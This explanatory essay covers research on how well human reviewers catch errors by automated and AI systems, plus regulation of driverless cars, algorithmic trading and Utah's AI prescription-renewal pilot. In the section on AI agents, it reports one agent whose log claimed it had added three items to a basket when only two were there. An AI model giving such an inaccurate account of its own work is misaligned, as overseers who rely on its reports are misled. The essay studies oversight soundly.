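The case for human oversight depends on whether a person who checks a machine's work makes harm less likely. A doctor who approves an insulin dose, for example, is useful mainly because she might notice an extra zero. Researchers have tested for decades how often people notice such mistakes, and have found that they do so less often than most lawmakers who require oversight seem to assume.

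Much of this research concerns automation bias, or relying too much on a machine. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a pharmacist might overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because the software raised no alert. In a *commission error*, a person follows the machine's recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. The pharmacist makes this error if the software recommends ten times the usual dose and she dispenses it despite contrary evidence in the patient's chart.

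### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the people who run it. The psychologist wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators. Operators usually had to watch the system and take over when it failed, and automation makes people worse at both tasks.

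An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over at a difficult time, when something unusual has gone wrong, and without a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that much time.

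Bainbridge cites experiments showing that when little changes, even highly motivated people can't monitor something effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Her most serious point is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is badly placed to tell when one of those decisions is wrong. He can't follow the calculation as it happens, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

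These problems get worse as failures become rarer, because the operator gets less practice and has less reason to watch closely. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The first people to supervise a new system may do better than their successors, because they learned the work by doing it themselves.

Not all of this applies to office work. Someone who reviews loan applications gets a new case every few minutes, so she isn't watching a display that never changes. The half-hour limit fits people on the loop, who monitor a system, better than people in the loop, who review each decision. But both groups can lose skill when a machine does the work, and both may have to judge decisions that the machine makes better than they do.

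### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Automation bias can affect experts too. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of professionals who read mammograms in British breast screening centres, using software that marked areas of each image that might be abnormal. In an earlier trial with 50 readers, the software made no significant difference to average performance, but that trial included few cancers that the software had missed.

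Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers who saw the software's marks recommended further tests for only 52% of the cancers. That rate was so low that the researchers showed the same images without marks to 19 other readers, who caught 68%.

| What the software had done | Cancers | Caught by readers with the software | Caught by readers without it |
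|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The largest gap was for images on which the software placed no marks. Readers with the software caught about two of the nine cancers in these images on average, and readers without it caught about four. Those with the software had used it before and knew that it rarely missed a cancer. The software also placed about two marks on a typical case, most of them false alarms, so an unmarked case was unusual and reassuring. Some readers may have searched these images less carefully, and others may have dismissed something suspicious because the software hadn't marked it.

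The readers' trust in the software did the most damage when the software missed a cancer, the error that a second check is supposed to catch. Trusting the software when it marks nothing can still be reasonable, because an unmarked image usually is normal.

The study probably overstates the effect. Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the software also did somewhat worse on cancers it had marked correctly, which misplaced trust can't easily explain. That difference could be chance, or the first group may have been more reluctant to recommend tests. If so, the software accounts for less than the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers. The test also contained far more cancers and software failures than a clinic would see. Six of the cancers were probably invisible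 on the images, but with those excluded, the results were still 61% with the software and 73% without it.

### Advice from a system known to discriminate

Reviewers can also fail when they don't trust the machine much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a test of this that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

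One group made decisions without AI advice. A second group received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI. The discriminatory AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

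Yet the professionals didn't follow the AI blindly. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, little more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the advice, but they often overrode it to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred.

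The experiment is weaker evidence about people whose job is to prevent discrimination, because the researchers paid participants for picking productive workers and reliable borrowers. Many employers give their recruiters similar incentives, though. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

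HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices tended to follow the bias in the advice.

### When a team does worse than the machine

Single experiments can mislead, so *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper compares these performances using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

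On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one experiment, an AI sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

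This is bad news for the premise that a person helps, because improving models will probably make more tasks resemble the hotel reviews.

However, results varied enormously between experiments. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A supervisor who lets most decisions through and stops a few might do better or worse. The experiments also mostly measured average performance, but a hospital might accept slightly lower average accuracy if its doctors prevented the few mistakes that could kill someone.

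### Experiments with AI agents

All of these experiments used software that gave advice on a single question. AI agents do much more before anyone looks at the result, and two small experiments from 2026 suggest that people miss the agents' errors too.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve employees of a large technology firm using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser at any point, and approve actions that can't be undone. The participants asked it to put a pizza in an online basket, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 31 attempts that neither hit technical problems nor ran out of time, the person and the agent together got 16 wrong,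 including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations.

One participant wanted garlic puffs and fries with the pizza. The agent logged that it had added all three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Because the log itself was wrong, the participant would have had to look in the basket to catch the mistake.

The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test, another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who had used the old display. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

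In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a later check fail visibly, and sometimes had a *silent* defect that passed the check. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how confident they felt.

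Participants readily recognised the visible failures, but they often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident. Many had made checks that were too general to expose the defect. For example, a programmer might test a discount calculator on one ordinary order but never on an order of zero. Some participants found evidence of the defect but misread it.

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users and heard accounts that fit Bainbridge's argument. One had checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another felt their coding skills were getting rusty. A third became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

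People also miss silent defects outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an access check written by an agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds apps. The check let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the fault reached more than 170 apps.

The older pattern therefore seems to hold for agents, but the evidence is limited. The experiments were small, used short tasks, and didn't compare the reviewed agent with the same agent working alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite several studies in which people and agents together did better than agents alone, so a person can help an agent and still miss many of its errors.

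### Errors that people do catch

People sometimes correct serious errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of child abuse and neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites an evaluation which found that staff overrode many of the software's mistakes. The Parliament Magazine notes that human operators have intervened when their autonomous cars were heading into danger, and that millions of users have spotted factual errors in language models' answers. In Anthropic's shop experiment, an employee stopped two agents from signing an onion contract that the employee knew was illegal under a 1958 law.

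In most of these cases, the person had a source of information besides the machine. A driver can see the lorry ahead whether or not the car has detected it, and the employee knew of a law that the agents had overlooked. Child welfare staff may know things about a family that are not in the database. A mammogram reader, by contrast, has only the image that the software has already analysed.

Better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch. Developers find visible failures first, because a crash or a failed test shows them where to look, and agents increasingly fix such failures themselves. A larger share of the errors that reach reviewers may therefore produce no visible failure. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors.

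### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that oversight rules can do harm even if reviewers catch a few errors. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on government use of algorithms and found that they assume people can provide oversight that most research suggests they can't. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. American judges, however, frequently override software that recommends releasing defendants, which has increased the number of people jailed before trial.

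His second argument is that the promise of oversight leads people to accept flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It still let judges use the scores in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. If judges are bad at correcting the scores, that condition did little to address the court's worries.

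A city council might make the same mistake with software that looks for benefit fraud. Suppose the software would wrongly accuse 1,000 people a year without review. The council would not let it run automatically, but approves it because an official will review every accusation. If the officials catch 20% of the errors, the city wrongly accuses 800 people a year who would have been safe if nobody had promised a review. The arrangement also shifts blame from the agency's leaders to the officials who review the accusations.

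Green concludes that an algorithm that needs constant correction should be improved or abandoned. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing any algorithm it wanted to use for serious decisions and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after approval.

The weakest part of his argument is the claim that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad systems. *Loomis* makes this plausible, but nobody knows how many governments would have refused the software without those rules. His conclusion is also less convincing for systems that are usually right but occasionally make a grave mistake, since a reviewer might be worth having even if she overrides only one case in a thousand. But his demand for evidence applies to those systems too, and a government can meet it by measuring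 how many errors its reviewers catch.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to review every output depends on four numbers. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, *L* the average loss from an error, and *c* the cost of a review. Reviewing an output then pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices. A wrong payment costs the firm €500 on average, and a review costs €4 of an accountant's time. If 2% of payments are wrong and the accountant catches 80% of them, each review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × €500 = €8, twice what it costs.

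If the agent improves until only 1% of payments are wrong, and she still catches 80% of the errors, each review saves €4, which only covers its cost. But she will probably catch a smaller share, because she has less practice, expects fewer errors, and a higher proportion of them are silent. The catch rates below are invented, since nobody seems to have measured how quickly they fall.

| Error rate (*p*) | Share caught (*d*) | Saving per review | Saving minus €4 cost |
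|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | €8.00 | €4.00 |
| 1% | 70% | €3.50 | −€0.50 |
| 0.5% | 50% | €1.25 | −€2.75 |
| 0.1% | 30% | €0.15 | −€3.85 |

From the first row to the third, the error rate falls to a quarter of its initial level, but the value of a review falls to less than a sixth.

If the firm makes 10,000 payments a month and 0.5% are wrong, it has 50 errors. Reviewing every payment costs €40,000 and catches 25 errors, which saves €12,500, so the firm would do better with no review. It would do better still with escalation, in which the software passes only doubtful cases to a person. Suppose it flags 500 payments, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The flagged payments have an error rate of 6%, so the accountant has good reason to look closely. If she catches 80% of these errors, she finds 24, almost as many as in the full review. The reviews cost €2,000 and save €12,000.

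Escalation works only if the software can identify doubtful cases. If it flagged 500 payments at random, they would contain only two or three errors, and reviewing them would lose money. Rabanser and colleagues found that, on one of their two tests, recent agents were no better than earlier ones at identifying doubtful cases.

Checking a small random sample has a different purpose, to detect changes in the error rate. The accountant might check 50 payments a week, at a cost of €200. If the error rate is 0.5% and she catches half the errors in her sample, she will find about one every eight weeks. If a faulty update raises the rate to 10%, she will find two or three a week. At about 2,500 payments a week, the fault would cost the firm €125,000 a week, so finding it one week sooner would save enough to pay for 12 years of sampling.

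Review can be worthwhile even when errors are rare, if each error causes a large loss. Suppose a wrong drug dose causes €1 million of harm on average, one dose in 10,000 is wrong, and the doctor catches 30% of the errors. A review that costs €10 then prevents €30 of harm on average. As AI systems become more reliable, reviewing every decision therefore makes sense for longer in a hospital's intensive care unit than in its accounts department.

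The rule leaves out the harm reviewers do when they overturn correct outputs, as the doctor who reviewed insurance refusals did. If the accountant wrongly blocks 2% of correct payments and each mistake costs €50 in late fees, that adds about €1 to the cost of every review. *L* also has to include the losses that errors cause other people, because a firm that counts only its own losses will review too little. A rejected job applicant, for example, loses far more than the employer does. Where a law requires a review, the firm has to carry it out even if it costs more than it saves.

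### What helps reviewers, and how good the evidence is

Independent information probably matters most. A reviewer who relies on the machine's account can't easily find errors in it, as the missing item in the pizza order showed. The bird and hotel experiments also suggest that people help when they have information the machine lacks. Baum and Laux argue that long use of a system can erode this independence. They give the example of an intensive care clinician who gradually learns to see danger where the warning software flags it, so that even when she overrides the software, she reasons partly in its terms. The evidence that independent information matters is consistent but indirect, because the studies compared different tasks and interfaces, not reviewers with and without an outside source.

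Explanations from the machine don't reliably help reviewers catch its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference on average, and Green cites experiments in which they increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Telling reviewers to form their own view first isn't enough either. The mammogram readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's marks. A clinic could instead make readers record a decision before the marks appear, which would at least show how often the software changed their minds.

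A reviewer can't do a one-minute check in ten seconds, so a company whose programmers each review twice as much code should expect less careful reviews. It is less clear that extra time helps once people have enough for a basic check. The agent users who found errors faster with the new interface could have used the time they saved to look for more, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Finding errors helps only if the reviewer also has the authority to reject the output. But the evidence that more authority produces better decisions is weak. Green points out that judges and other officials already have this authority and often use it badly. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject any recommendation, and many used that freedom to follow their own preferences. Formal authority may also make little difference when reviewers put their employer's interests first.

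There is a good rationale for having reviewers practise with planted errors, but little direct evidence that it works. Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. She warned against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. A firm can avoid this problem by telling its accountant that some of the invoices in her queue are tests. The tests also measure *d*. If she catches 60 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones. Training alone isn't enough, however. Green cites research showing that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. This also casts doubt on how much it helps that the EU AI Act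 requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias.

How often reviewers override the machine is easy to measure but hard to interpret. European data protection authorities treat constant agreement as a sign that a person isn't really involved. Green objects that calling for more overrides doesn't fix a faulty system, because people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. Two accountants might each block 100 of 10,000 payments. If 80 of the first accountant's blocks are correct but only 10 of the second's are, the first is protecting the firm while the second is mostly delaying its suppliers. Someone else has to check samples of both the blocked and the approved payments to tell the two accountants apart. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they rarely got such feedback, and without it a reviewer can repeat the same mistake for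 years.

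## Where regulators have let machines act alone, and on what terms

If reviewers miss many of a machine's errors, a regulator may protect people better by limiting what the machine can do than by requiring someone to approve each decision. Regulators have set limits instead of requiring approval for automated share trading and driverless cars, although both can cause great harm within seconds. The US state of Utah plans to do the same for repeat prescriptions, but doctors there were still approving every one in October 2026.

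These cases are the best evidence that a regulated task doesn't always need a person involved in each decision. But in each case, the machine may act alone only on certain terms, and people still do a lot of related work.

### The UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that sets technical standards for vehicles adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, such a system handles all the driving and must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still apply to vehicles without traditional driver controls.

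Under these rules, people do most of their work before and after the journey. A manufacturer needs an audited *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a product's life. These might specify who can approve a software update and how soon engineers must investigate a near miss. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in service, report how they perform, and equip them to record safety-relevant data.

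The manufacturer must first show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a company claims that its driverless taxi can safely carry passengers in one city at up to 60 km/h, except in snow. It must support this with narrower claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, detects when snow starts to fall, and stops safely if a camera fails. Each claim needs its own evidence from simulation, test tracks or public roads. An inspector who doubts the claim about camera failure can ask for more tests of it.

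Deaths are too rare for a company to prove its cars are safe simply by driving them. Road crashes in the United States kill a little more than one person per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below one per 100 million. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its driverless taxis cover over four million miles a week, so driving that far would take about 75 weeks. A safety case can use other evidence, but it may miss a danger nobody thought of, which is one reason to keep monitoring the cars in service.

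The requirements that UN News lists don't include a person who watches each car remotely or helps when it gets stuck. A manufacturer that relies on remote help would still need to explain what the car does if the connection fails, because otherwise it could hardly show that the risk is reasonable. National law can require more, as in Germany, where driverless cars have needed a "technical supervisor" since 2021. This person must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and clear it to carry out a manoeuvre.

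### Waymo's remote assistants

A Waymo taxi can request help from a person when it can't determine how to proceed, for example when a police officer is waving traffic around a fallen tree. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles.

The agents answer specific questions, and the car can use or reject the answer. They don't drive the cars or monitor them continuously. Some agents, all in the United States, are also trained to work with emergency services and handle the aftermath of a collision.

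In Baum and Laux's terms, a remote agent isn't a gate for ordinary driving, because the car decides without her. She is hardly a switch either, since she sees only the situations in which the car requests her input. If the car is wrong but confident, it won't send a request, and she won't know about the error.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Waymo and six other companies about their remote workers. His report, Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, makes several criticisms:

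- None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help.
- Waymo is the only one with remote agents abroad. They make up half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence, not an American one.
- Messages take longer to reach the agents abroad, at about 250 milliseconds each way compared with 150 for those in the United States.
- The companies claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a Waymo car followed bad advice and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

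Waymo replied that its agents only give advice. It also argued that network infrastructure matters more than physical distance, and pointed out that it checks agents' driving records and criminal histories and tests them for drugs.

The criticism about delay is fairly weak. The research Markey cites found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and he acknowledges in his report that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote advice. An agent needs seconds to look at a scene and answer, so another tenth of a second makes little difference. Delay would matter more for Tesla, whose agents can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

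The school bus incident is more serious. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent, so a person introduced the error and the car failed to catch it. A car requests help when its software cannot determine what to do, so it is poorly equipped to check the answer. Bainbridge described the reverse problem, in which human operators had to judge a computer's decisions.

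The lack of data on interventions is the most important criticism, because outsiders need that data to tell how much the cars depend on people. Waymo's own figures do limit how much help the cars could be getting. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the company provides over 400,000 rides a week. Even if every agent were always busy, that would be less than two minutes per ride, so the agents can't be driving most of these taxis. But they could be answering a short question on every ride or intervening at length on one ride in twenty, and the figures are consistent with either.

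Several companies told Markey that if a car can't reach an agent in time, it moves to a *minimal risk condition*, typically by pulling over. Markey takes this as an admission that the cars depend on people. But it also means the cars can stop without a person's help. Markey is right that this helps only if the car can reach a safe place by itself. A car that stops on a railway crossing because it can't interpret the signals needs a quick answer from an agent.

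### Trading within limits

Financial regulators have long let machines act alone. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines things such as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with limited or no human intervention. The law has applied since 2018 and doesn't require anyone to approve individual orders.

Under MiFID II and its technical standards, a firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its release. At first, the algorithm may trade only within preset limits, such as a cap on the value of its orders. Automatic controls must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. While the algorithm runs, the trader in charge and a separate risk control function must monitor it in real time. The firm must also have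 a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

In the United States, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule is less specific than the EU's about testing and kill functions.

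A firm needs to limit the total value of its orders as well as the size of each one. Suppose it blocks any order above €1 million. That control stops a bug that turns a €50,000 order into one for €5 million, but not a bug that sends the €50,000 order 200 times. Every order would pass, and the firm would buy €10 million of shares instead of €50,000 worth.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million through a fault of this kind on 1 August 2012. It had installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and the eighth began running an old, defective function. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The SEC found in 2013 that Knight had no adequate control on its total exposure. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

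Nobody could have approved those orders one by one, because they went out at about 1,500 a second. A working limit on the total would have stopped them without anyone having to notice. But the Market Access Rule already required controls, so a requirement doesn't ensure that firms have good ones. The emails also show that people who could intervene may not notice a warning.

Trading suits this approach because the firm can express much of the danger in numbers, such as the price of an order or the value of its holdings. A limit that blocks unfair rejections by a hiring agent would be much harder to write. A cap of 900 rejections a week would limit the harm, but it wouldn't distinguish fair rejections from unfair ones.

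### The stages of Utah's prescription pilot

A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, together with the agency that regulates a profession, suspend certain rules for a company that wants to test an AI system. Utah used this law to make its exception to the licensing rules for prescribing. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce described the chatbot Doctronic, made by a company of the same name, as the first AI that would legally prescribe routine refills (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

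A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. Doctronic checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription and asks her about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes her case to a doctor. It may handle only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed for her, from a list of about 190 common ones that excludes controlled substances such as strong opioids. It can't change the dose.

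The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
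3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the physician is a gate in the first phase and has only asynchronous control in the other two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes human review of a 10% sample in the second phase and random sampling in the third. That would withdraw human review much faster than the agreement allows.

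Accounts also differ on what the first 250 refers to. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes human review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The signed agreement counts 250 patients across all medicines. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval.

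The new rule is considerably stricter, because the old rule's 250 patients could have included very few who took a particular kind of drug. It is slightly less strict than requiring 250 patients per drug group, since someone who renews three blood pressure medicines counts three times.

### The first results, and who judged them

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months. Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic passed the remaining 28% to a physician. Reviewers thought 69% of those referrals were right and 31% were overcautious.

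Out of 100 requests, then, the AI would renew 72. Physicians would agree with about 66 of these and want to know more about the other six. The AI would refer the other 28 to a physician, including about nine that didn't need it. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the state's explanation that these patients got a telehealth appointment. Overcaution wastes their time, but it is the safer mistake as long as a doctor is available and the patient doesn't run out of medicine.

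Fierce Healthcare points out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They had a reason to want the system to succeed, and they judged each case from the information the AI had collected. If the AI didn't ask about a recent fall, a reviewer might not know that anything was missing. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which could address the conflict of interest but will address gaps in what the AI collected only if the evaluators have another source of information about the patients.

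Some reports give a higher agreement rate of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and usually thought the request unnecessary. Reviewing only these disagreements can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it. For a fair measurement, the second physician would also have to check a sample of the renewals that the first approved.

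For newer pilots in which an AI starts a treatment, the state requires at least 95% agreement before the AI can send prescriptions without prior review. Doctronic would fail that test with the 91% figure and pass with the 97% figure, so the choice of figure could decide whether a system advances. Doctronic's own 2025 agreement lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but gives no pass mark.

A perfect score may also be the wrong target, because doctors disagree with each other. The State of Utah told the medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but agreement doesn't show that a decision was safe. Two doctors could approve the same renewal without knowing that the patient has a kidney problem.

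### What 250 clean cases could show

Suppose the first 250 patients had all received correct decisions. By the 3/*n* rule, the state could be reasonably confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. If Doctronic then handled 10,000 similar patients a year, up to 120 could still get a wrong decision. Some errors would be harmless, such as renewing a vitamin the patient no longer needs, but others might not be.

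Reviewing 250 cases is enough to catch a system that is often wrong, but much less likely to reveal rare dangers. If one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous combination of conditions that the AI mishandles, there is a 78% chance that none of the first 250 has it. The cases are also spread across many different drugs. If 2% of the patients took blood thinners, the state would have seen only five of them, far too few to show that the AI handles these drugs safely. Counting 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs largely solves this second problem.

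The second phase adds better evidence, since the upper bound would be about 0.24% after 1,250 clean cases in total. But the prescriptions in that phase have already gone out, so the patients bear some of the risk of the test. A physician who finds a mistake the same afternoon might still stop the pharmacy from dispensing the medicine.

Even 1,250 correct decisions wouldn't show how patients fare a year later. Someone whose blood pressure slowly falls on an unchanged dose might look fine at each renewal and later faint. To find such harms, the state would have to follow patients over time and compare them with similar people who renew their prescriptions the usual way.

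### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter demanding the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it didn't address the board's concern about the later phases, when physicians would review renewals afterwards, and then only a sample of them.

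Other critics focused on the evidence. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the law professor Michelle Mello noted that there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe and effective.

The state's strongest reply is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than critics assume. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that covering doctors often approve requests from a queue with limited review. Utah pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Going without a medicine can also do harm. A patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets and can't see a doctor for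 six weeks may be better off with an imperfect check today than with a thorough one after the wait.

The memorandum admits that this comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her, but a chatbot has only her answers and a record of what pharmacies dispensed. A full medical record also matters most in long-term illness, because a doctor needs to see how the patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed. The office still recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring them to, because a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor.

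It also proposed stricter rules for the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. The AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding and planned operations, and refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The proposals would also require current laboratory results for these drugs, which is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's claim that the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

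### The position in late 2026

In July 2026 Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In October a physician still had to approve every renewal (Origo, 2026, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*). The original 12-month agreement ended that month, and the state held that any continuation needed a new decision. By early November the state had kept the programme but removed two drugs from the list, the heart medicine flecainide and the headache medicine butalbital.

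Utah's renewal pilot is weaker evidence against the need for human oversight than its publicity suggests. The state has agreed to let an AI renew prescriptions alone once it has met certain conditions, but the reported results all come from a phase in which a doctor approved each renewal, so they don't show what happens without that approval.

The state has meanwhile authorised AI to start some treatments. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face and can prescribe eight topical acne medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after they are issued, and then checks at least 10% each month. Nolla met the medical board before starting, and a physician chosen by the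 board oversees the reviews.

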